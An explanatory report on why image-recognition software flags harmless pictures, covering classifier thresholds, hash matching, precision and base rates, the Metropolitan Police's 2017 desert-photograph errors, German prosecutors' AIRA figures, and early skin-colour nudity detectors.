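# When image-recognition software flags harmless pictures: the London desert photographs and other documented errors

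## How software flags a picture and how its errors are counted

Police forces, online platforms and schools use image-recognition software to search pictures for nudity, child sexual abuse or weapons. A seized phone can hold tens of thousands of photographs, and the largest platforms receive billions of uploads a day, more than any staff could look through. The software checks pictures quickly but sometimes flags harmless ones. London's Metropolitan Police said in 2017 that its software mistook photographs of deserts for indecent images, and a camera system at Kenwood High School in Maryland mistook a bag of chips for a gun.

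This report covers unintended errors about what a picture shows. It excludes face-matching software, software that detects AI-written text, and pictures made to deceive image-recognition software.

### From pixels to a score

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, and each pixel consists of three numbers between 0 and 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue. Pure bright red is (255, 0, 0) and black is (0, 0, 0). *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* (Farid, 2021) gives the size of an ordinary 12-megapixel photograph as 3,000 by 4,000 pixels, or 36 million numbers. None of these numbers labels a person, a gun or a beach. A classifier is a program that takes in the numbers and returns a single number, called a score, for how strongly the picture belongs to a category such as nudity or guns.

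Most current classifiers are neural networks, which carry out simple arithmetic in a long series of steps. In the classic design, the first layer multiplies the values in each small patch of the picture by a set of numbers called weights and adds up the results. Some sets of weights give a high total where the patch contains an edge, others where it contains an even stretch of one colour. Each later layer does the same to the totals from the layer before it, and the last layer produces a single total, z. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) then converts z to a score between 0 and 1. A strongly negative total gives a score near 0, a total of zero gives 0.5, and a strongly positive total gives a score near 1.

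A training program sets the weights, using a large number of pictures that people have labelled as belonging to the category or not. The weights start out more or less arbitrary. The program scores a picture, compares the score with the label (1 for yes, 0 for no), and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the score closer to the label. It repeats this with more pictures until the scores stop improving. According to the notes that accompany *open nsfw*, Yahoo trained its nudity classifier this way, on pictures its editors had sorted into those suitable for work and those not.

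The score therefore depends on the labellers' judgements and on the pixel patterns that happened to go with their labels. It is at best a probability for pictures like those used in training, in the same proportions. A score of 0.9 on someone's holiday photograph does not necessarily mean a 90% chance that the label is right.

### Where to put the threshold

The software flags a picture if the picture's score is above a threshold that somebody has chosen. A harmless picture that it flags is a false positive, and a picture that it should have flagged but didn't is a miss.

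Raising the threshold produces fewer flags, and so fewer false positives and more misses. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson for programmers, illustrates how a threshold works with a spam filter. A message that scores 0.51 goes to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5 and to the inbox if it is 0.95, while a message that scores 0.99 counts as spam either way. In practice, some harmless pictures score higher than some indecent ones, so no threshold can prevent both kinds of error. Suppose a beach photograph scores 0.7 and a badly lit indecent picture scores 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 flags both, 0.8 flags neither, and 0.65 flags only the beach photograph. To get both right, the classifier would have to score the indecent picture higher than the beach photograph.

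The choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which varies greatly between uses. Vera Wilde's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (Internet Policy Review, 2026) describes research classifiers at the central cybercrime unit of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, which have false positive rates of 5 to 7%. The unit tuned them to miss as little as possible because they are meant for devices that police have seized on reasonable suspicion, where overlooking something is the worse mistake. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tests ways to remove pictures of children from the collections that developers use to train image generators. The best method found 93.9% of the pictures with children and wrongly flagged 35% of those without. At that rate the developer loses about a third of the usable pictures,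 which is expensive but leads to no accusations, whereas the same rate would be intolerable in a messaging app.

*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the nudity detector NudeNet to check the output of image generators. It raised the threshold to 0.8 because NudeNet produced too many false positives at lower settings. Yahoo's notes to *open nsfw* advise developers to collect test pictures that fit their own definition of "safe" and choose a threshold from the results.

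### Looking up known pictures

Hash matching is a different technique, though news reports often treat the two as the same. It compares a numerical fingerprint of a picture, called a hash, with a list of hashes of known illegal pictures, and does not judge what the picture shows. Analysts confirm that a picture is child sexual abuse material (CSAM, the term that platforms and many laws use), then compute its hash and add it to a shared list. When a user uploads a file, the platform computes the file's hash and checks whether it is on the list.

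The simplest hashes find only exact copies, since changing a single pixel changes the whole hash. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes. Farid explains them with a deliberately crude example, which uses the average red, green and blue values of the whole picture as the hash. A photograph of a welder has the hash (92, 88, 73) and one of a sunflower has (155, 153, 17). As points in space, these are about 106 units apart. A recompressed copy of the welder might have the hash (91, 88, 73), one unit from the original. A rule that counts anything closer than, say, 10 units as a match would match the copy to the original but not the sunflower.

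Millions of unrelated pictures share the same average colour, so real systems use much longer hashes. Farid's next version cuts the picture into 36 blocks and records the average colour of each, but two different landscapes with blue sky over green hills could still match. Hash matching therefore has its own false positives, which arise when a picture's layout resembles that of a particular listed picture. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, explains that similar-looking pictures of different things can match, and that dissimilar pictures of the same thing will not.

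The distance limit involves the same trade-off as a classifier's threshold, except that a higher limit produces more matches. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), which deal with intimate pictures shared without consent, would have companies consider how common such pictures are on their service and what share of the matches are false, and keep a written record of how they balanced the two.

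Errors can be very rare with a well-designed hash. Levy and Robinson (2022), in *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms*, report that large private tests of PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hash, suggest a false positive rate of around 1 in 50 billion when nobody is trying to fool it. Outsiders cannot easily check such figures because, as Wilde points out, independent researchers have no access to the operational database and have to test on substitutes. Rates this low matter when the volume is high. At a billion uploads a day, 1 false match in 10,000 would mean 100,000 wrong matches daily.

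Hash matching cannot find new pictures. According to *Understanding CSAM detection*, an explainer from the industry group Tech Coalition, companies may use classifiers alongside it for that reason. A classifier can score a picture that nobody has seen before, so it can be wrong about any picture.

### Counting the errors

The false positive rate is the share of all harmless pictures that the software flags, while precision is the share of flagged pictures that it flagged correctly. *Privacy-preserving Moderation of Illegal Online Content* (Stockwell, Wake and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the standard measures of moderation software. A person whose harmless picture is scanned should care about the false positive rate, while a police officer or moderator looking at a flag needs to know the precision.

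The base rate connects them: the share of all examined pictures that really belong to the category sought. Write b for the base rate, f for the false positive rate and c for the share of the sought pictures that the software catches (engineers call this recall). Out of all the pictures examined, the software rightly flags a share c × b and wrongly flags a share f × (1 − b). Precision is the first of these divided by their sum:

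$$\text{precision} = \frac{c \times b}{c \times b + f \times (1 - b)}$$

In an invented example, a device holds 100,000 pictures, of which 100 are indecent. The software catches 95% of the indecent pictures and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. A second device, checked with the same software, also holds 100,000 pictures, but 10,000 of them are indecent.

| | Device with 100 indecent pictures | Device with 10,000 indecent pictures |
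|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.1% | 10% |
| Right flags | 95 | 9,500 |
| Wrong flags | 4,995 | 4,500 |
| Misses | 5 | 500 |
| Precision | about 1.9% | about 68% |

More than 98 in 100 flags on the first device are wrong, although the software performs no worse there than on the second, because the 5% of harmless pictures it wrongly flags far outnumber the pictures it correctly flags. A single flag on that device is therefore useless as grounds for accusing the owner. Flags still help with sorting, because an officer who opens every flagged picture has 5,090 to look at instead of 100,000 and will find 95 of the 100 pictures being sought.

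A seller could truthfully call this software 95% accurate, because it sorts 95,000 of the first device's 100,000 pictures correctly. But a program that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate on the same pictures.

To reach 90% precision on the first device while still catching 95% of the indecent pictures, the software would need a false positive rate of about 0.01%, or roughly 10 wrong flags among 99,900 harmless pictures. The same arithmetic applies when engineers look for damaged buildings in photographs. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) calculates that if 5% of a city's buildings are damaged, even a system that finds all of them needs a false positive rate below 0.58% to reach 90% precision.

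The base rate depends on whose pictures are scanned. It is higher on devices that police seize on suspicion than in the messages of a whole population, so a precision figure from one setting does not apply to another. *Explaining the technology for detecting child sexual abuse online*, by the children's rights organisation CRIN, cites a European Commission statement that the CSAM classifier of Thorn, an American non-profit, can run at 99.9% precision, meaning that 999 of every 1,000 flags are right. If that figure came from a test in which half the pictures were abusive, the same classifier at the same threshold would have a precision of about 9% where only 1 picture in 10,000 is abusive.

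The false positive rate varies less than precision from one set of pictures to another, but it still varies, because some harmless pictures are harder to classify than others. *KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026), which presents a child-safety filter, reports tests of several nudity classifiers on 1,054 pictures from the sexual category of a public test set, 683 of them unsafe. NudeNet had a precision of 74%, but the published figures imply that it flagged about half of the 371 safe pictures. Its precision was still that high because the base rate of unsafe pictures was high. Another classifier, FalconsAI, had a precision of 91% but missed 59% of the unsafe pictures. On 11,685 photographs with no people in them, each classifier wrongly flagged only about 1%. The 5% in the invented example is therefore a simplification, because a phone full of beach holiday photographs would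 probably produce more false positives than one full of pictures of receipts.

### What people mean by "error"

All these counts depend on someone having already decided which pictures are harmless. In real cases, people use "error" for three separate failures, each of which needs a different remedy.

The simplest kind of error is a misreading, in which the software scores a picture as containing something that is not there. Examples are the desert photographs, the bag of chips, and the flowers that, according to Wilde, classifiers for abuse material sometimes flag. A better classifier would make fewer of these mistakes.

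In a context error, the software is right about what the picture contains, but the law or the circumstances make the picture harmless. *MONET* (2026) describes a large collection of pictures for training image generators. Its developers discarded every picture that scored above a cut-off for nudity, and one group of pictures in the results consisted mainly of mild or safe ones, where the nudity was typically in sculptures and paintings. Yahoo warned its users about this problem in a passage quoted in *Image Synthesis from Yahoo's open_nsfw*: "what may be objectionable in one context can be suitable in another." More accurate recognition would not help much, because the missing information, such as who took the picture and why, is often outside the picture.

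Whether a false positive is a misreading or a context error depends on the category the classifier is meant to detect. Wilde also mentions a baby in a nappy among the false positives. If the classifier looks for bare skin, it has read a harmless picture correctly and the error is one of context, but if it is supposed to recognise abuse, it has misread the picture.

Mishandling is an error people make after the software flags a picture, whether or not the flag was correct. For example, a moderator may close an account without opening the picture, or an alert may go out as though someone had already confirmed it. Human review, in which a person checks a flagged picture before anyone acts on it, is supposed to stop wrong flags. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) recommends more human review where a company has set its hash matching to miss fewer matches,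 because that also increases false positives.

Software can correctly flag abuse material and still implicate the wrong person. Wilde reports that in 2024 specialist prosecutors in North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open around 2,300 investigations because the people referred to them had done nothing wrong. Someone had hijacked their social media accounts and posted abuse material, which automated detection then flagged. A prosecutor had to read each referral before dropping it.

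## The Metropolitan Police and the desert photographs

The accounts of the desert photographs all go back to one interview, published by the Daily Telegraph on 18 December 2017, with Mark Stokes, then head of digital and electronics forensics at London's Metropolitan Police (the Met). His department searches the phones, computers and other devices that officers seize. It had processed 53,000 of them in the previous year, according to Engadget's *London police will use AI to look for child porn*.

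The department already used software to search the pictures on those devices. Gizmodo, retelling the interview, described it as custom image-recognition software that looked for drugs, guns and money. It was worse at identifying nudity. Stokes said that it sometimes came up with a desert and "it thinks its an indecent image or pornography". Stokes added that "lots of people have screen-savers of deserts" and that the software "picks it up thinking it is skin colour".

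Stokes's explanation is plausible, because sand and some skin have similar colours, but it does not show how the software worked. A program that counts skin-coloured pixels would make this mistake, and so could a neural network that relied heavily on colour.

The detail about screensavers suggests that the number of flags may have overstated the problem. Computers come with a small set of stock pictures, so the software could have flagged the same desert photograph on hundreds of devices. If it did, a list of hashes of known harmless pictures would have removed most of the repeats. It is not known whether the Met kept such a list.

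British police grade indecent images of children from category C to category A, the most severe, and courts use the grades in sentencing. In 2017 officers did this by eye, but Stokes hoped that AI would be able to do it within "two to three years" and spare them some of the distress. The Met was also considering moving its data from its own data centre to a commercial provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, whose computing power would help to train the AI.

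### What the Met did not publish

No public source names the existing software or its supplier, or explains how it scored a picture. None gives an error rate, the number of desert pictures or the total number of pictures searched. Stokes said only that the error happened "sometimes", which is too vague a basis for calculating a false positive rate or precision.

No one has reported that a desert photograph led to an arrest, a charge or a delay in returning somebody's phone. Such harm was unlikely because people still looked at the images and graded them. An officer who opens a flagged picture and sees dunes can dismiss it in a second or two. The errors wasted time, but nobody has said how much.

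The published accounts also don't mention indecent pictures that the software missed, though misses matter more in this work than false positives. If the software did depend on skin colour, it may have missed indecent pictures in black and white or under coloured light. Stokes was in a good position to know about the desert error and had no obvious reason to invent it, so there is little reason to doubt it. But a single remark about one kind of false positive is very little evidence of how good the software was overall.

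### How the retellings merged two systems

Within a day, other outlets had conflated the software the Met was using with the AI it wanted. *British police AI keeps tagging desert photos as 'nudes'* (2017), published by the Philippine site Inquirer, opened by stating that the Met used AI to scan suspects' phones and computers for images of child abuse, then turned to the desert photographs. Stokes was still only planning to use AI this way.

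Alphr's *The UK police's porn-hunting AI can't yet tell the difference between deserts* described the AI as "hunting the internet" for child pornography, although Stokes was talking about devices already in police hands. Alphr also wrote that the existing tools used machine learning, but none of the quoted remarks confirms this. SiliconANGLE's *AI will review child abuse images so police won't have to* (2017) said police had to search 53,000 devices for evidence of child abuse. Engadget gave the same figure as the department's whole workload, which is more plausible because the unit also searched for drugs and guns.

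Gizmodo treated the two systems as one program at different stages of development and wrote that it "can't tell the difference" between a desert and a naked body. Stokes had said only that the software sometimes got deserts wrong. Engadget was more careful, describing the current software and its trouble with nudity before turning to the more sophisticated tool the force hoped to have later.

In the interview, Stokes described a nudity search in a general-purpose tool, so the interview provides no evidence about classifiers trained on abuse images. In the merged version, a program built to recognise child abuse finds it in pictures of sand and the police rely on the result, which would be alarming.

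But classifiers for abuse images did exist by then, and at least one had a published error rate. Lancaster University (2016) announced a toolkit called iCOP, which looked for new abuse material on peer-to-peer networks, where users exchange files directly. It analysed file names together with the pictures and videos themselves. In tests on real cases, its false positive rate was 7.9% for images and 4.3% for videos, results the university called highly accurate.

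### What became of the forecast

Stokes's timeframe of two to three years ended between December 2019 and December 2020. By then the British government had announced a system close to the one Stokes wanted. It was part of the Child Abuse Image Database (CAID), a national collection of the abuse material that police have found in investigations. CAID went live in December 2014, and by 2019 it contained 13 million images and was growing by about half a million every two months.

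In July 2019 the Home Office's *Pioneering new tools to be rolled out in fight against child abusers* presented three additions to CAID. One searched seized devices for known images, another looked for matching scenes in different pictures, and the third, a classifier, sorted images by severity. An officer could grade up to 200 images an hour, and the classifier was supposed to raise that to 2,000. Police Professional's *AI to reduce the burden on child abuse Investigators* (2019) adds that the developers trained the algorithms on a large subset of CAID's images, and that the Met was among the forces that piloted the tools.

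Stokes therefore appears to have been right, with some months to spare. But the Home Office said that officers would still have to look at the images, and it was discussing with senior judges how prosecutors might use machine grading. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Government investment could fund AI to help in fight* (2020) reports that in February 2020 the minister Victoria Atkins spoke of extra money to "upgrade" CAID, which could go towards developing AI for analysts.

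Some of the largest time savings came from hash matching. In the Home Office brochure *Child Abuse Image Database (CAID)* (2024), one police user reports that a case with 10,000 images used to take up to three days and now takes an hour after matching against CAID. Officers can then concentrate on the pictures that police have not seen before. Hash matching itself would be very unlikely to flag a photograph of a desert.

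The remaining pictures still need a classifier or a person. The British technology company Roke sells a classifier trained on CAID, and Roke's *Vigil AI CAID Classifier* (2025) lists what it can do. It processes up to 1.44 million images an hour and works inside Griffeye and LACE, two forensic programs for examining seized material. It sorts pictures into six groups:

- three grades of CSAM
- "indicative" pictures
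- legal adult pornography
- "benign/distraction"

A desert belongs in the last group. Because legal pornography has a separate category, the classifier also has to do more than detect bare skin. Its accuracy is not public. The datasheet has only "Please contact for details" beside "Classifier Accuracy", and the Home Office gave no figure in its 2019 announcement or its 2024 brochure.

The Met seems to have moved more slowly than the technology developed. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met considers AI to quickly identify child sexual abuse victims*, the force announced that it was "exploring" the use of AI to grade and triage abuse images, was talking to several companies and was testing how the technology could work. Police Professional's *MPS explores use of AI to quickly identify CSA victims* (2026) dates the announcement to 13 April 2026, more than eight years after the Telegraph interview.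 At the time, officers could still spend hours reviewing seized material by hand, and specialist officers would remain responsible for decisions under the new system.

The Met's announcement does not mention the 2019 pilot, and the force has not explained publicly why it was still exploring the idea seven years later. Possible reasons include the accuracy of the classifiers, money, procurement and the rules of evidence. Stokes was roughly right about when a grading program would exist, but expected the Met to depend on one much too soon.

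### The German prosecutors' figures

More published information is available from Germany. ZAC NRW, the North Rhine-Westphalia cybercrime unit whose false positive rates of 5 to 7% were mentioned earlier, is part of the prosecution service in Cologne. It has been researching the use of AI on seized evidence since 2017 and, with partners, developed a tool called AIRA ("AI-enabled rapid assessment").

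Its developers had to solve a legal problem that the Met's cloud plan also faced, since a company that stores abuse images may be breaking the law. Brodowski (2024), in *AI for the Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Materials in Germany*, explains that under German law data count as abuse material for as long as anyone could extract an illegal picture from them. According to a 2021 announcement by Microsoft, which worked on the project, an algorithm in the authorities' own data centre therefore breaks each picture down irreversibly, until a person can no longer recognise anything in it. Only the result goes to the cloud. A classifier then sorts it into one of four categories: abuse of children, abuse of teenagers, legal adult pornography, or anything else. Investigators can correct a wrong category, and the developers use the corrections for further training.

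The unit's own account of the error rate is in ZAC NRW's *Statement for the public hearing* (2023), which it submitted to a committee of the German parliament. It reports that AIRA found more than 90% of the relevant illegal content, with a false positive rate "in the mid to low single-digit percentage range". The other published figures differ somewhat, partly because they measure different things:

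| Date | Source | Result for the material sought | Errors on harmless pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Microsoft | 92% of all pictures put in the right category | no separate figure |
| March 2023 | ZAC NRW | more than 90% found | "mid to low single-digit" per cent |
| November 2024 | Brodowski | more than 95% found | "false-positive results" under 10% |
| September 2026 | Wilde | no figure | 5 to 7% |

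Microsoft's 92% is the share of all pictures sorted correctly, so confusing children with teenagers also lowers it, and it depends on the mix of pictures in the test.

Brodowski's slides describe a system that appears to be AIRA or a closely related one, though they do not name it. They give its precision as above 90%. The "under 10%" may therefore be the share of flags that were wrong rather than the false positive rate. If the system finds 95% of the illegal pictures and has a false positive rate of 5%, its precision reaches 90% only if about a third of all the pictures are illegal. That may be true of a test collection or some suspects' hard drives, but it is very unlikely to be true of an ordinary phone.

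Wilde reports a figure of 5 to 7% from the unit's internal research, slightly higher than what the unit told parliament. Wilde writes of several classifiers and may not mean the version of AIRA that the unit had described three years earlier. None of these sources gives the number of test pictures or describes the harmless ones.

Wilde's article is the only source for the flowers and the baby in a nappy, and Wilde does not say how often either error occurred. Wilde attributes such errors to shortcut learning, in which a classifier learns to rely on features that happened to accompany the label in its training pictures. This is a reasonable but general explanation of the flowers, and nobody has published a test showing which feature of a flower raised the score.

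Martin Steinebach, who develops such classifiers at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology, told the same parliamentary hearing that a realistic error rate for previously unknown abuse images is around 10% on average (Bundestag, *Wortprotokoll der 30. Sitzung*, 2023). He explained that someone who regularly looks at legal erotic pictures of 20-year-olds will set off many more false alarms than someone whose phone is full of landscapes. A photographer of children's birthday parties might also set off more than average. Since he used landscapes as an example of pictures that cause little trouble, the Met's problem with deserts looks like a weakness of that particular software, or at least of its generation.

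### Why investigators accept false positives

Steinebach also told the hearing that developers could lower the false positive rate to 1 in 1,000, but the classifier might then find only 1 or 2 in every 1,000 of the pictures it was looking for. As a more typical result, Steinebach cited a system developed with the police in Brazil, which found 84% of the abuse images and had a false positive rate of 5%.

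In a hypothetical case, a seized computer holds 50,000 pictures, 500 of them illegal. At one setting, the classifier finds 90% of the illegal pictures and wrongly flags 6% of the others. An officer would have to open 3,420 flagged pictures, 2,970 of them harmless, which would take about 17 hours at the British rate of 200 an hour. Opening every picture on the computer would take 250 hours. At a stricter setting, the classifier finds 60% of the illegal pictures and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The officer would finish in about four hours but miss 200 illegal pictures instead of 50.

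The stricter setting saves 13 hours, and probably fewer in practice, because an officer can recognise a flower quickly. It also misses 150 more pictures, which might include the only one of a child whom the police have not yet identified. An officer can correct a false positive by looking at it, but nobody may ever look at a picture that the classifier missed. A unit with seized evidence and people to check it will therefore usually choose the looser setting.

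Brodowski starts from the German courts' constitutional duty to establish the true facts and concludes that people must filter out the false positives. How serious a miss is depends on the case. If the software has found many illegal pictures on a device, Brodowski considers it acceptable to miss a few more, presumably because the evidence is already strong. If the missed picture is the only one, or if the police are trying to avert a danger, Brodowski accepts a miss only "within limits".

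The unit can also tolerate false positives because suspicion had already led to the seizure. Markus Hartmann, the prosecutor who heads ZAC NRW, told the hearing that AI is very well suited to checking an existing suspicion quickly and thoroughly, but unsuited to creating one. If companies used AI to scan everyone's private messages, even a single-digit false positive rate would bring far too many innocent people to the attention of the authorities. On a seized computer, the same rate mainly gives an officer more pictures to look through.

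AIRA took longer to reach everyday use than its backers expected. In 2021, members of parliament asked the federal government about it, citing a press report that it would be ready by the end of that year. The government replied, in *Künstliche Intelligenz im Einsatz gegen Kinderpornografie*, that it had no plans to use the software itself. In September 2026, Wilde still described ZAC NRW's classifiers as research systems, not tools in operational use.

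Brodowski considers systematic errors a bigger problem than the overall error rate. A classifier that misses pictures at random will probably still find some of the many on an offender's computer, but one that always misses a certain kind of picture may find nothing on the computer of someone who collects that kind. The Met's software made the opposite systematic error. It flagged desert pictures that an officer could dismiss at a glance.

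## Why sand can pass for skin

Stokes thought that the Met's software mistook the colour of sand for that of skin. Eighteen years earlier, Forsyth and Fleck had reported in *Automatic Detection of Human Nudes* (1999) that their program wrongly marked desert sand as skin, along with wood, some kinds of rock, certain foods, and the skin and fur of some animals.

Programmers wrote the rules for early nudity detectors largely by hand. These detectors mark every pixel in the colour range of human skin, then measure how much of the picture is marked. The more elaborate ones also check whether the marked areas are smooth and fit together like parts of a body. Colour is a sensible place to start because skin gets its colour from blood (red) and melanin (yellow to brown), and so occupies only a small part of the range of possible colours, but sand shares some of that part.

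### A colour rule, worked through

The simplest description of skin colour is a short list of inequalities. Jure Kovač, Peter Peer and Franc Solina published one in 2003, for finding faces in daylight photographs, and developers of nudity detectors took it over. Platzer, Stuetz and Lindorfer (2014), in *Skin Sheriff*, reprint it in their description of a detector for forensic work. A pixel counts as skin if its red, green and blue values (R, G and B) pass all seven tests:

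| Test | Sand (194, 178, 128) | Sky (135, 206, 235) | Dark or dimly lit skin (80, 55, 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R above 95 | pass | pass | fail |
| G above 40 | pass | pass | pass |
| B above 20 | pass | pass | pass |
| Largest minus smallest above 15 | pass (66) | pass (100) | pass (35) |
| Gap between R and G above 15 | pass (16) | pass (71) | pass (25) |
| R greater than G | pass | fail | pass |
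| R greater than B | pass | fail | pass |
| Counts as skin? | yes | no | no |

This pale sand passes by one unit, since a gap of 15 between red and green would fail. More orange sand, such as (200, 140, 90), passes easily. The skin in the last column has suitable proportions of red, green and blue and fails only because it is too dark. In brighter light, the same skin might be recorded as (120, 83, 68) and pass.

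A companion rule for very bright skin requires a red value above 220, so it doesn't help here. Before applying the rule, Platzer and colleagues stretch each picture's contrast so that its darkest pixel becomes black and its lightest becomes white. This helps the rule detect skin in some underexposed photographs. It would make little difference to a photograph of a dark-skinned person in front of a white wall, because that picture already runs from nearly black to white.

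Platzer and colleagues found that, on a large collection of hand-labelled photographs, the Kovač rule marked 92.9% of the skin pixels as skin, but also 31.5% of the non-skin pixels. The later steps therefore have to correct many false matches.

### Why a better colour rule doesn't solve it

One way to stop missing dark skin is to ignore brightness. Fleck and Forsyth, in *Naked People Skin Filter*, describe a rule that does this with logarithms. Leaving out a small random term, it first converts each colour value x to L(x) = 105 × log₁₀(x + 1), and then calculates two differences:

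$$R_g = L(R) - L(G), \qquad B_y = L(B) - \frac{L(G) + L(R)}{2}$$

Doubling the light roughly doubles R, G and B, which adds the same amount to all three logarithms and hardly changes the differences. The two differences can be plotted as a point, whose angle around the origin gives the hue and whose distance from the origin gives the saturation, or strength of colour. A pixel counts as probable skin if its hue is between 110 and 150 degrees and its saturation between 20 and 60, or if its hue is between 130 and 170 degrees and its saturation between 30 and 130. It must also lie in a smooth area.

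By this formula, which ignores brightness, the dark skin in the table has a hue of about 136 degrees and a saturation of 24, so it now passes as skin. The pale sand, with a hue of 167 degrees and a saturation of 17, is slightly too grey to pass. But the orange sand, with a hue of 150 degrees and a saturation of 32, still passes.

No colour limits could separate skin from sand completely, because some of their colours are the same. The best evidence comes from *Statistical Color Models with Application to Skin Detection*, a 2002 journal paper by Jones and Rehg, who worked at the computer company Compaq. They collected 13,640 photographs from the web and had the skin in them marked by hand, which gave them nearly a billion labelled pixels. Of the 959,955 exact colours that occurred as skin, 97.2% also occurred as something else.

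Jones and Rehg counted pixels instead of writing limits. For each colour, they divided its share of all skin pixels by its share of all other pixels, and treated the colour as skin if the result was above a threshold. If a light brown makes up 0.02% of skin pixels and 0.005% of the rest, the result is 4, so a program with a threshold of 3 marks that colour as skin wherever it appears, including on a dune. At one threshold, their program found 80% of skin pixels and wrongly marked 8.5% of the others. At a lower one, it found 90% and wrongly marked 14.2%. The errors were dense on wood and copper-coloured metal but sparse on a picture of flowers.

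### From marked pixels to a nude

A photograph of a face also contains skin, so a nudity detector has to do more than detect it. *Finding Naked People* (Fleck, Forsyth and Bregler, 1996) presented one of the first programs to try this. The program marks pixels as skin using the logarithmic colour rule and a texture check. The check smooths the picture's brightness, subtracts the smoothed version from the original and measures the difference, which is small for skin and large for gravel. The program then slightly enlarges the marked areas to fill gaps such as shiny highlights. If they cover at least 30% of the picture, it looks for a body.

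The program finds the edges inside the marked areas and pairs up those that run nearly parallel. A long, straight strip between two such edges might be part of an arm or a leg. The program joins strips of similar width into limbs and then tries to connect the limbs, for example as two thighs below a trunk about twice as wide as either. It rejects arrangements with crossing limbs and those that a human hip could not produce. If it can build at least one acceptable group, it reports a naked person.

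Fleck and colleagues tested the program on 138 pictures of naked people and 1,401 harmless ones. Using only colour and texture, it flagged 86.2% of the nudes and 7.4% of the harmless pictures. Adding the search for a body lowered the false positive rate to 3.4%, but also lowered the share of nudes found to 52.2%, because the search missed close-ups without limbs and many side views. The harmless pictures that the program flagged contained people, animal skin, wood, bread or off-white walls. It also had trouble with industrial scenes, because they were full of parallel edges.

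Most of the harmless pictures (1,241) came from the California Department of Water Resources and showed landscapes, animals and industrial sites. Only 58 came from a set of pictures of clothed people, mostly faces. A family's holiday photographs would have been a harder test. When Forsyth and Fleck added about 2,900 stock photographs for their 1999 paper, the false positive rate for colour and texture rose to 11.3%. They concluded that marking skin alone could not make a useful tool.

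Jones and Rehg got better results with less information. They gave a small neural network seven numbers about each picture: the percentage of skin pixels, how likely those pixels were to be skin, the size of the largest patch, the number of patches, the share of colours absent from the training photographs, and the picture's height and width. They included height and width because pornographic pictures are often framed to fit a standing or lying figure. The most common false positives were close-ups of faces.

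| Detector | Nude or pornographic pictures tested | Harmless pictures tested | Share of nudes found | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleck and colleagues, with body search | 138 | 1,401 | 52.2% | 3.4% |
| Forsyth and Fleck, colour and texture only | 565 | 4,289 | 79.3% | 11.3% |
| Forsyth and Fleck, with body search | 565 | 4,289 | 42.7% | 4.2% |
| Jones and Rehg | 5,241 | 13,970 | 85.8% | 7.5% |
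| Platzer and colleagues | 811 | 12,524 | 65.7% | 6.4% |

The table can't be used to rank the detectors, because the test pictures differed so much. Jones and Rehg took their harmless pictures from ordinary websites, and many were probably icons and other graphics that no skin detector would flag. Ap-Apid's detector (2004) examined the three largest patches of skin and their positions in the picture. On Ap-Apid's own test pictures, it found 94.77% of the nudes and wrongly flagged 5.04% of the harmless ones. When Platzer and colleagues combined the method with their own colour rule and ran it on their pictures, it found 58.9% and wrongly flagged 8.6%. This was not an exact repeat, but I would trust the 58.9% figure more for pictures from an unknown source.

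### How a dune gets through

A dune that fills the frame covers well over 30% of the picture. The texture check may not rule it out, because Forsyth and Fleck shrank their test pictures to at most 128 by 192 pixels. At that size, one pixel replaces nearly 500 pixels of a 12-megapixel photograph, so grains and small ripples blend into an even tone. Larger ripples can survive the shrinking, but the program measured only fine texture. Forsyth and Fleck blamed this limit for their worst result, in which the program flagged 12 of 20 pictures from a stock-photo disc of desserts.

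The body search looks for long, smooth strips between parallel edges. The crest of a dune and the edge of its shadow can run side by side with an evenly lit slope between them, and two or three such slopes might pass for limbs. Nobody has published a separate error rate for dunes. The nearest evidence is from a disc of pictures of the Colorado Plateau, a dry region of bare, reddish rock, where the program flagged 8 of 20. It also flagged 3 of 20 pictures of Egypt. A disc of beach photographs in the same test was not among the worst, perhaps because sea and sky take up much of a typical beach picture.

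Ap-Apid's simpler check offers even less protection. It relies on nudes showing large connected areas of skin, which clothes usually break up in ordinary photographs. A bare dune also shows large connected areas of sand.

### Skin colour in police software

Police forces used detectors of this kind. Choudhury, Rogers and colleagues (2008), in *A novel skin tone detection algorithm for contraband image analysis*, added a skin-colour filter to File Hound, a program that more than 100 law enforcement agencies were using to search hard drives. They reported 20.64% false positives, 0.81% misses and 78.55% accuracy. These figures add up to 100%, so each appears to be a share of all the test pictures. If so, the filter flagged more than 20.64% of the harmless ones.

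Eleuterio and Polastro, two members of Brazil's Federal Police, wrote NuDetective, a free program for finding child abuse images at crime scenes. *An overview of NuDetective Forensic Tool* explains that the program applies the Kovač rule and then a version of Ap-Apid's method. To save time, it first shrinks large pictures to 0.01 megapixels, which would smooth out a desert even more. The paper lists sand, wood, leather and hair as materials that can confuse skin detectors. The developers cared most about speed and about missing few abuse images, and an examiner looked at whatever the program flagged.

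Platzer and colleagues wrote in 2014 that "almost every" pornography filter was based on skin detection. The London police software, in use three years later, could easily have worked this way, which would fit Stokes's explanation, but its method is unpublished.

### What learned networks changed

Programmers gave up hand-written rules gradually. Jones and Rehg let their program learn skin colours from examples, but chose the seven measurements themselves. Later detectors compared small patches of a picture with patches that were common in the training pictures. *Evaluating Performance of an Adult Pornography Classifier for Child Sexual Abuse Detection* (2020) describes this step as a response to the weaknesses of relying on skin colour. Deep neural networks, which have many layers, also learned what to measure.

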